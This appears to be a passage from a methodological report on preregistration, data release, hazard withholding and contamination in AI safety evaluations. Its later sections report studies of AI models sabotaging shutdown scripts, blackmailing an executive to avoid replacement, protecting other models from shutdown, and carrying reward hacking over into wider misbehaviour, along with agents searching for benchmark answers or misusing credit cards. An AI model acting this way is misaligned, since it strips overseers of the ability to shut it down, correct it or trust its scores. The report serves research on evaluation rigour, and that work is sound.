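Goldacre's figures show that papers often depart from their registered plans, but registration may still change what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

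Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported about half the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, though a trial that measures many outcomes will often show a benefit on one of them by chance.

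Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause, since NHLBI publishes nearly all its large trials and missing failures would make results look better, not worse. They also doubt that researchers had run out of good drugs to test, because regulators had already approved all the treatments. They give more weight to improvements in ordinary care, which leave a new treatment less to add, and to NHLBI's greater involvement in designing and running the trials.

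The decline also appears among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 7 of 14 earlier trials of this kind found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. The earlier trials also relied more on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to change than death rates, but by this count that difference doesn't explain the decline.

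The timing of registration is a bigger problem for the argument. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their researchers registered before publication, but many must have done so when the trial was well under way. Registration could still have committed them to an outcome before they saw the results, but not from the start of the trial.

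Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown a cause. Disappointing results are common in very large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably explains some of the change in the heart trials, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

### Choosing the design before registering

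A researcher can follow a registered plan exactly and still have picked a design that was likely to give the desired result. The philosopher Mariusz Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking" in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* and argues that even perfect preregistration would not prevent it.

Maziarz argues that researchers gain from publishing something new, which at first means a positive result and later often means contradicting one. He also argues that results depend on choices that are all defensible, and cites an analysis of 19 social science studies in which differences in research design changed the results about as much as differences in data analysis did. Researchers who know their field can therefore guess which design will produce a novel finding, register it and carry it out honestly. For example, a drug company might enrol only the patients most likely to benefit,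 or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects, which makes it easier for patients to guess what they are taking. If many teams do this, the field fills with careful, registered studies that contradict each other.

AI developers could do the same with little effort. In Zhang's experiment, which of two models looked safer depended on the judge prompt. A developer who had learned this in private could register the favourable prompt, run the test once and report it faithfully, and a reader who checked the paper against the plan would find nothing wrong.

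Defenders of preregistration have partial answers, several of which Maziarz reviews himself. Hardwicke and Wagenmakers argue that a plan reduces bias to the extent that it limits the researchers' choices, so even an imperfect plan can be worthwhile. Lakens sees the purpose of preregistration as letting others judge whether the test could have proved the prediction wrong. Lakens's reply works fairly well against pre-hacking, because critics can inspect a registered judge prompt and try a different one, though it works less well when only the developer can run the model.

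Rubin objects that a plan helps readers judge how demanding a test was only if researchers are not allowed to deviate from it. Lakens thinks some deviations make a study's conclusions more valid, and replacing the mislabelled sycophancy questions is a good example. When the old and new rules both make sense, as in Tarnwick's case, reporting the results under both answers most of Rubin's objection.

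The evidence on whether registration works is mixed. Maziarz cites Brodeur and colleagues, who studied 15,992 test results in economics and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce both selective analysis and selective publication. He also cites a finding that reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one planned hypothesis. In a Dutch clinical trial, observers saw researchers make some decisions without realizing there were alternatives, and researchers can't register choices they don't know they are making. These findings don't count against registering a study, but a reader can learn very little from a registration number alone.

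Maziarz suggests, among other remedies, running many defensible versions of an analysis and reporting them all. This is much easier in AI than in medicine. The 18 main analyses in *Safety Under Scaffolding* are a modest example. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18, the multi-agent scaffold in 15 and ReAct in 12. But the analyses differ only in which benchmarks and models they include and how they treat unreadable answers. Pre-hacking would happen in the choice of prompts, scaffolds and judge, so an evaluator who wants to rule it out should register a range of those and publish every result.

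## Releasing prompts, code and transcripts

A reader who compares a report with its plan can see whether the authors switched outcomes, but not whether they counted correctly. Tarnwick might report the outcome it registered, the change in harmful answers, as an increase of 1.2 points even though a bug in its script had dropped every answer in Spanish. Someone outside Tarnwick would need the prompts, code and transcripts to catch that error.

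### What each item lets a reader check

| Released item | What a reader can check with it | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the wording pushed the model towards the result | Whether the test fits the claim |
| Scoring code, with any judge prompt | Whether the code counts what the paper describes | How the authors treated refusals, blanks and borderline answers |
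| Environment (the simulated computer, files and tools) | Whether the task was possible and whether it had shortcuts | Whether the model failed or the software did |
| Settings | Whether the model had its reasoning mode, tools and enough time | Whether a different score elsewhere contradicts this one |
| Transcripts | What the model did to get its score | Whether it cheated, misunderstood or got lucky |
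| Human ratings, listed by rater | How often the raters disagreed, and on which answers | Whether the human standard is reliable |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Whether the exclusions favoured one result | How many attempts lie behind a striking example |

Failed runs are the easiest item to leave out, because readers don't know they exist. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, an audit of AI judges, Zhu and Zhang (2026) disclose a batch of 100 calls that gave no valid readings because of a software mistake, and a day of testing that they threw out after two copies of their program wrote to the same folder. Readers can see that Zhu and Zhang discarded the data for technical reasons and not because of the results.

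### Rerunning, repeating and retesting

Rerunning an analysis means running the original code on the original data. It should give the same numbers, and it catches mistakes in arithmetic and coding. Repeating an experiment means collecting new answers with the same prompts, environment and settings, which catches flukes. Retesting a claim means deliberately changing something, such as the wording or the model, to see whether the conclusion still holds. Only retesting is likely to expose a flaw in the design, because a badly worded prompt will produce the same misleading result however often people repeat the experiment.

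Authors should state whether their release lets others check the results, rerun the original exchanges with the model, or both. For example, *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) withholds the raw prompts, the model's responses and a US consumer finance agency's records. It states that others can check its counts, metrics and confidence intervals but can't replay the original exchanges.

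Rerunning an analysis also lets a reader try other defensible choices on the same data. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) revisits a ranking of eight model variants by how consistently each inferred the structure of a prompt. It examines seven of its own claims and assumptions for choices that could change a headline result even if the models' outputs stayed the same. An outsider could do the same with any paper that releases its raw outputs.

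### Study 329

The antidepressant trial known as Study 329 is medicine's best-known example of a reanalysis that overturned a paper. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, sponsored the trial, which compared paroxetine (Paxil) with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in depressed adolescents. *Duty to Warn* gives the group sizes as 93, 95 and 87. A 2001 article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

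In 2015 outside researchers published a new analysis based on the company's internal reports and the patients' records. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, according to MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective*. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the treatments were equally good. Neither drug did better than placebo on any outcome specified in the trial's plan.

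The reported harms changed even more. The BMJ reports that the original article listed 265 adverse events with paroxetine, while the new team counted 481. The case report forms, on which doctors had described each patient's problems, explain part of the difference. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, the team used the forms for 34% of the 275 participants and found events it considered suicidal recorded under mild labels such as "mood lability". Someone with only the article's table of events could not have found this, because the table contained the labels but not the descriptions.

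Reanalysts can have interests too. The team disclosed that a law firm had paid one member to analyse company documents for a class action over the trial. Deciding whether a description amounts to suicidality also takes judgment, but the forms allow a third party to make that judgment again. Other trials have shown the same problem. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* describes a comparison of nine trials of the antidepressant duloxetine in which coded tables and written narratives suggested different numbers of suicide-related events. The researchers judged the narratives more informative.

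A reanalysis doesn't necessarily correct the record. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading article on the trial. The journal didn't attach a formal expression of concern to the article until October 2025. A judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

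### The dispute over shutdown

An AI evaluation's score is rather like a coded label in a drug trial, and the transcript is like the doctor's description that the label summarizes. In 2025, a dispute over whether AI models resist being switched off depended on what the transcripts contained.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown script so it could finish, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so less often.

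Palisade released transcripts, and a Google DeepMind team used them to build its own version of the environment before Palisade had shared the code. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
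| A shutdown might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to complete what looked like their main task, and that the experiment was too ambiguous to provide much evidence of a drive to survive.

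DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next problem, so the 93% of runs outside the 7% were not all sabotage. They could include, for example, an attempt to hand in the answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The clearer instructions set the priority and also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes done nothing in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore come from telling the model more clearly what to do. No failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

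DeepMind's researchers also had a model classify Gemini's written reasoning, and they checked a sample of the classifications by hand. In the version with an advance warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89% of the non-compliant runs, which the researchers could not have learned from a success rate alone.

Palisade had also tried stricter wording of its own, which did not eliminate the behaviour. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes one prompt in which allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Most models resisted less, but the resistance rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade accepted ambiguity as one possible cause but not as the whole explanation. Palisade's stricter prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's when DeepMind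 tried them in its own environment.

Readers of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* raised a more basic objection. They argued that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that works this out and acts on it is worrying whether or not it values its own survival. One of the researchers replied that the problem would be much easier to solve if a sentence in the prompt could reliably override the behaviour. Another reader thought the original instruction to allow a shutdown was already fairly clear.

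DeepMind's results make it hard to interpret the original experiment as evidence of a survival drive. They are much weaker evidence that the behaviour is harmless, since people who write instructions for AI agents will not always think to say which ones take priority. DeepMind's team accepts this and calls it a risk of accidents.

Both sides had something to gain. Palisade Research briefs members of Congress and officials on the dangers of AI, and it cited the shutdown results in a fundraising appeal when it had about seven months of funding left. Google sells Gemini, one of the models that had resisted shutdown, and would rather customers blamed the test's wording than the model. Readers could look at the transcripts, so they did not have to choose between the two organisations by their motives.

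Others could also run the test, because Palisade had made its code public. A participant with a day job used it to test o4-mini 100 times during a one-week research sprint organised by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports sabotage in 15% of those runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance or to a change in the model. When the participant repeated the test with DeepMind-style instructions, the rate fell to zero.

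The argument has continued with newer experiments. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later DeepMind finding that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves when the prompts did not stress the importance of the models' goals. Song, whose team had found models protecting other models from shutdown, told Fortune that her prompts contained no such language, which anyone with both sets of prompts can check.

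### Replicating Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tests during training later misbehaved in unrelated situations. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes the effect as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the effect at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They did not have Claude's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or Anthropic's training tasks, so they used four models that anyone can download and built their own tasks.

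The researchers first told the models about three ways to cheat on coding tests but asked them not to cheat. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most of the training settings they tried. In the four most misaligned runs of this kind, the models misbehaved in 4.0–6.4% of test cases overall. The researchers then replaced the hints with training on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. Only the two Olmo models, made by the Allen Institute for AI, learned to cheat this way, and their overall misalignment ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

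One test, Frame Colleague, accounts for most of the increase. The smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of cases on that test, but in 39% when retrained with a different random seed. On general questions about its values, the model from the first run gave misaligned answers only 5.5% of the time. Its overall increase is also uncertain, because a comparison model that could not cheat drifted slightly towards misalignment too.

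This result supports Anthropic's claim that learning to cheat can spread into other bad behaviour, but not that it does so consistently. It can't show why the effect was weaker, because Golechha and colleagues used smaller models and different training, and changed the evaluations to remove false alarms and some grading rules specific to Claude. Golechha and colleagues could have ruled out one of these explanations if Anthropic had released its training tasks.

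*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* was released with code, some of the trained models and links to full transcripts of the misalignment tests. Its summary labels the alarming excerpts as hand-picked. A commenter downloaded one of the models and ran a check that the write-up alone would not have allowed, deleting the model's written reasoning and letting it answer again. The model still cheated in all 20 attempts, so the reasoning probably did not cause the cheating.

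Tests are much easier to repeat when the developer releases them, but the results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulated offices in which models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, and Anthropic published its methods so that others could build on them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one on corporate espionage to test whether a new way of prompting made models behave better. The models refused to spy, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing, so there was no bad behaviour for the new prompting to reduce.

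Newer models may be safer, or they may have learned to recognise two well-known tests. The preregistration stated that a result like this would not count against the method, and the paper concludes that a real test needs less public scenarios. Releasing scenarios can therefore make them less useful for testing later models, and it can also spread hazardous details.

### Searching large transcript collections

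Some groups now release thousands of transcripts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton University, published the logs of 21,730 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Its researchers used a language model to search the logs and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. A table of success rates would not have shown either behavior, and finding the answers online might have raised an agent's score.

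METR's MALT dataset contains transcripts that people have reviewed and labelled for behaviour that undermines an evaluation, such as cheating or deliberately doing badly. Researchers can use the labels to measure how well an automated monitor detects such behaviour. Some examples occurred naturally, while in others METR prompted the model to misbehave. A monitor's score on the prompted examples may be too optimistic, because a model might cheat more obviously when instructed to.

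Neither people nor models search transcripts well enough alone. Suppose that 1% of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs, or about 217, contain a certain fault. A person who reads 100 runs at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one faulty run. A model can read them all, but if it catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 1,270 runs, of which only 15% will be faulty. A person therefore has to read the flagged runs before reporting how many are faulty. They should also read some of the unflagged runs, although even if they find no faults in 300 of those, the model could still have missed about 200 faulty runs.

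### A good release package

The best test of a release is whether a stranger can reproduce the paper's main number without emailing the authors. The package therefore needs a short guide to the files and a script that produces every figure in the paper from the raw ratings. The files should be in a format that software can read. Study 329's reanalysts received tens of thousands of pages of forms and had to copy data into spreadsheets by hand.

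Tarnwick's guide might include this passage:

> We sent 700 requests to each of two models, with safeguards on and off, and the package contains the resulting 2,800 transcripts. We removed hazardous passages and marked each cut. *Recount* recreates every number in the report from the scorers' separate ratings, and *rerun* sends the requests again. We include 63 runs that failed when a server stopped, and all the pilot runs. The report has ten excerpts. We drew nine at random from the answers that two scorers rated harmful, and chose the tenth by hand because it was the most detailed. We found real names, email addresses or passwords in 31 transcripts and replaced each with a label, such as PERSON-1, using the same label for the same person throughout. The scorers then rated those 31 transcripts again, and no rating changed.

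The sentences on excerpts matter because readers tend to assume a printed transcript is typical. Hand-picked examples are fine as illustrations if the authors label them as hand-picked and publish the other transcripts.

A job title and a small town may identify someone as well as a name does, so removing personal data includes removing such details. Replacing each name with a consistent label preserves the meaning, since a reader may need to know that the person a model flattered in one message is the same person it deceived in the next. In trials with human participants, the consent form has to cover release. Authors should cancel any passwords or access keys they find as well as deleting them, because their search may have missed a copy.

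### When the model has changed

Even a complete release of prompts, code and transcripts may not allow anyone to repeat an experiment if the model has changed or its developer has withdrawn it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the choice between a closed model and one with downloadable weights limits what researchers can conclude. They define a closed model as a service that takes in text and returns text through a process users can't see.

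The researchers identify three problems with closed services. First, a provider may update or retire a model, so readers can no longer test earlier findings on the same version. The researchers cite a prime-number recognition test on which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable. Second, closed services combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and other software, so a researcher can't tell which part produced an answer. Third, these services usually withhold information such as the probability the model gave to each possible word.

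Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model good enough to show that a behaviour can occur. They consider closed models adequate only in principle for measuring how a model behaves or comparing it with others, because to their knowledge no provider offers a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions and trustworthy assurances of both. They rule out closed models for studies of a model's internal workings, which are impossible without the weights.

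The hidden parts of a closed service give safety researchers another reason to test with the safeguards off as well as on, as Tarnwick does. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could still evaluate such a service as a whole if providers kept versions fixed.

Their advice to prefer downloadable models is sound for general claims about language models, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one company's closed product is safe. That researcher could also run the same test on a downloadable model and keep a copy of the model. If the closed model's score later changes while the reference model's stays the same, the test software is probably not to blame. Anyone can still reanalyse an experiment's transcripts after the model is withdrawn, when the experiment itself can no longer be repeated.

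Rerunning the same requests can give different results even when nobody has announced a change to the model. Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidate answers, then sent the same requests the next day. Only 78% returned the same full ranking, below the 99% they had required in advance. Everything the provider disclosed about the model was the same on both days.

In a follow-up with 1,000 calls, repeats agreed 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so waiting a day did not cause the disagreement. The same test on four providers gave typical same-day agreement of 74% to 88%. One possible cause is that providers process many users' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang could not confirm this from outside the providers' systems, but they found that a model on a private server gave the same ranking 98.7% of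 the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% under heavy load, excluding malformed replies.

The 78% exact agreement makes AI judges look less reliable than they would be for most safety scores, because a ranking of ten answers counts as different if any two swap places, and many of the answers were nearly tied. The top choice stayed the same 95% of the time, and the order of any given pair stayed the same 98.6% of the time. Someone repeating Tarnwick's test should therefore expect a few individual answers to change and should compare the overall rates. Zhu and Zhang estimate by simulation that combining five rankings at each step would raise exact agreement to 98%.

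They propose that papers state how precisely the authors specified the model they used. If authors give only a model's name, they can describe little more than what the service did at the time. A provider's fixed version identifier should mean that the weights stay the same, but the surrounding software can still change. Researchers get closest to an exact repeat by running their own copy of the weights on recorded hardware and software, though they still have to test whether it gives the same answers.

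### Settings that papers leave out

Many papers don't give enough detail for a reader to try to repeat the test. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 studies that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of testing. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. If a paper omits this, a reader who gets a different score can't tell whether the model has changed or the original test was run with reasoning off.

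Most of these papers were not about AI safety, so the rates in AI safety may be better or worse. The audit's best-known number is how far the tested models lagged behind the best available, but this is less certain than its rates of missing settings. The typical lag was 10.45 points on an index of ability when the researchers estimated missing test dates, and 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. The difference may be because authors who report dates also choose newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late.

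Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, so they have some interest in finding that authors need one. They also share some of the data on individual papers only on request, which is a weak form of release because it depends on them continuing to reply. Most of the missing settings would take almost no effort to publish. The test software can log the date, the full request and the version name that the provider returns with each answer, and authors can release that log with the transcripts.

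## Withholding hazardous details and test questions

Before releasing its transcripts, Tarnwick cut the passages that could help someone cause harm. It left in the rest of its 700 requests, and any developer can now train a model to refuse exactly those requests. Such a model would look safer than it is, so Tarnwick will have to write new requests before it tests Corvane's next model.

Evaluators therefore have two reasons for withholding material, hazard and contamination, which they need to treat differently. A developer is usually a good recipient for a hazardous finding about its own model, because it can fix the problem, but it is the worst recipient for a secret test question. Removing a dangerous detail can make a question safe to print but doesn't keep the question out of training data. Contamination stops mattering when the evaluator retires the test, while a dangerous method may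 stay dangerous for decades. If an evaluator writes only that it withheld material "for safety reasons", readers can't tell whether it was concerned about hazard or contamination.

### Deciding about each item

Evaluators should decide separately whether to release each prompt, answer and finding, because when they make one decision for a whole dataset, they tend to withhold harmless items along with dangerous ones. The table lists five questions to ask and Tarnwick's possible answers for two items.

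| Question | A detailed answer that Corvane 5 gave with its safeguards off | A new request for testing Corvane 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could misuse it? | Someone with basic training and a motive | A developer that trains on it, even by accident |
| What does it add to public knowledge? | It brings together scattered facts | Nothing dangerous, but the wording is new |
| Would a summary or harmless example serve? | Yes: the general subject and the scorers' ratings | Yes: a similar request that isn't in the test |
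| Who else could inspect it? | A government institute that employs biologists | An outside group that doesn't train models |
| When will Tarnwick review the decision? | In a year, or when the same information becomes public | When it retires the test |

Public knowledge is the hardest of these to judge. A file that gathers hundreds of textbook facts and marks the useful ones might be dangerous, even though a single fact doesn't become dangerous by appearing in a test.

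Even a finding that contains no science can be hazardous. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions. One theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question in it. The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, call the theme CA-1 and don't name its subject. Publishing the figures without the subject lets readers see a serious gap in the safeguards without showing malicious users what to ask. The case for secrecy will weaken as developers close the gap, so a decision like this needs a review date.

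### Levels of release

In 2026, Canada's AI safety institute issued official guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the country's industry department. The institute's default is to maximise transparency, but it lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with safety-critical contents, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors, and test sets at risk of contamination. In place of a hazardous dataset, it recommends publishing a description of the contents, an explanation of how the evaluator built and checked the data, and possibly some invented examples.

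The guidance is part of a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as "a case for maximum transparency". That slightly overstates its openness, because the Canadian institute wants evaluators who publish tests of misuse to withhold "all features" of the metrics, protocol and test sets that could assist malicious actors. Almost any detail could assist someone slightly, so under a strict reading evaluators would publish little about biology or hacking tests. They can keep the exception reasonably narrow by asking what each item adds to public knowledge.

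The institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors and developers. Dividing the trusted actors into researchers and government bodies is useful because the two groups have different weaknesses as inspectors.

| Level | Suitable material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Scores, methods, number and type of questions, harmless or redacted examples | Readers can't check the questions |
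| Vetted researchers | Prompts and transcripts of moderate hazard | The owner of the data chooses its own inspectors |
| Government bodies | The most hazardous questions and answers | Officials may not publish their criticisms |
| The developer alone | A working way around its safeguards, until it has fixed them | The developer may prefer that nobody else finds out |

An evaluator can publish results and describe its tests without releasing any questions. SecureBio reported an unreleased model's results on four question sets and described the formats, which ranged from multiple choice to open answers scored against a guide. According to its principles for model assessment, SecureBio has also published reports separately from the developers, for example on GPT-5.5, so the developer isn't the only source for the findings.

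Researchers can also split one study between levels. The public release of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, includes the scoring guide, the analysis code, the overall results and descriptions of the 24 scenarios with placeholders for the sensitive details. Outsiders can examine the method but can't check whether a placeholder hides a trivial question.

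*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) makes its testing framework public but releases its prompts only after individual review of each request. Applicants must agree not to pass the prompts on or use them to produce biological agents. A malicious applicant would agree to both conditions, so the protection comes mostly from the review. Such review is difficult because intent is harder to verify than identity, as Marshall and colleagues point out in discussing how to vet scientists for access to less restricted models.

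Vetting can also exclude critics. An owner who dislikes an applicant's earlier work could cite safety to refuse access, and nobody would know the real reason. Owners should therefore publish their criteria and how many requests they accept and refuse, and let someone else hear appeals.

### Judging a test without its questions

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in developers' model reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

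| Group | What the report must state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (3 criteria) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which scores would indicate danger or safety; an example question and answer | Whether the test fits the claim |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and any changes to it; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human scorers: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For a judge model: which model, its instructions and whether anyone checked its scores | Whether the scoring is reliable |
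| Elicitation (3) | The model version; the safeguards and any attempts to get around them; the prompts, tools and limits | Whether a low score could reflect a lack of effort |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Comparison (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Otherwise: why there is none and what replaces it | Whether the score is high or low |
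| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its basis; what would have changed it; a forecast; the time staff had to consider the results; any disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows |

Even if a developer withholds a test's questions, stating how many there are lets readers estimate the score's margin of error. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4. With that many questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a virology test of 279 questions, but the developer excluded 172 that needed images. That leaves 107 questions and a margin of about 9 points. The report also gives the experts' score on the same subset, 21.1%, so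 readers can compare the results fairly.

The answer format can matter just as much. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct option per question. When SecureBio required the models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that didn't show up in the easier format. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. Still, a reader who knew the format could have been suspicious of the tie.

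Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have changed its conclusion. All three researchers had helped write the standard. It appeared after the reports, so the omissions are better evidence of what readers lacked than of companies breaking a rule.

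McCaslin and colleagues don't expect developers to print dangerous details. A developer can black out major parts of the example question as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In an invented sample, McCaslin and colleagues have the developer state roughly how many words it cut and where the question ranks in difficulty. A developer may leave out ways around its safeguards if it shares them with at least one outside party, such as a government institute. If it can't show how thoroughly it tested the model without revealing sensitive details, the report should include an outside party's statement that the work was rigorous. The developer then loses no points for the omission.

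The standard measures only reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it well. Two of the standard's authors work at SecureBio, which supplies tests to developers and restricts access to some of its questions. They therefore have some interest in a standard that accepts tests with private questions, although it also makes those tests easier to criticise.

### Held-out questions and canary strings

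Contamination can distort a score even when a model has seen the test only once. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text containing different numbers of copies of a maths test. With a single copy, models could predict the test material better than the researchers estimated was possible by training on clean text. The size of the effect may differ in today's leading models, which have far more parameters than the largest model in the study (344 million).

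A held-out set is the questions an evaluator keeps secret while publishing the others. If a model does much better on the published questions, it has probably trained on them. New questions can serve the same purpose. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did well on a set of coding problems and that there was no contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes a later check in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but that would hardly explain such a gap.

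Suppose Tarnwick writes 1,000 requests for Corvane 6, publishes a random 300 and keeps the other 700 secret. Corvane 6 gives harmful answers to 4% of the published requests and 10% of the secret ones. The 6-point gap has a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it, and 10% is the better estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers. If the true rate were 10% for both groups, a gap of up to about 4 points could easily arise by chance, so this comparison would miss mild contamination.

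A small gap may also appear because training on the published questions raised both scores, so it doesn't prove that a model is clean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that contaminated models were also more confident on unseen questions that resembled the ones they had trained on. The Canadian institute warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of a test substantially reduces the risk. It says the exact proportion is an open question, and suggests that impartial third parties hold the secret questions.

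Even a secret set of test questions doesn't stay completely secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the questions there. The contract should require the developer to delete them and not train on them, and the evaluator should replace some of the questions regularly.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data must have included text containing it. The best-known string belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce it. The post also cites Dave Orr of Google as confirming that Google does not filter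 by canary string. Google instead filters for the benchmark questions themselves.

A model may know a benchmark's canary string without having seen the questions, because people also put the string in blog posts about testing. It may also have trained on a copy of the questions that lacks the string. Many later benchmarks built their own strings around the BIG-bench one, which makes it harder to tell which test leaked. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the method depends on developers knowing about the strings and acting on them, so it can't stop a developer who wants to cheat.

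Watermarking depends less on the developer's cooperation. The evaluator rewrites the questions so that their wording follows a hidden statistical pattern, then checks whether a model has picked up the pattern. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tested this on models with a billion parameters and found stronger evidence of contamination when the training data contained more copies of the benchmark. Evaluators should still be cautious about any contamination test run after training. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on reasoning models and found that most performed little better than chance in some realistic cases.

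### A restricted benchmark and a public one

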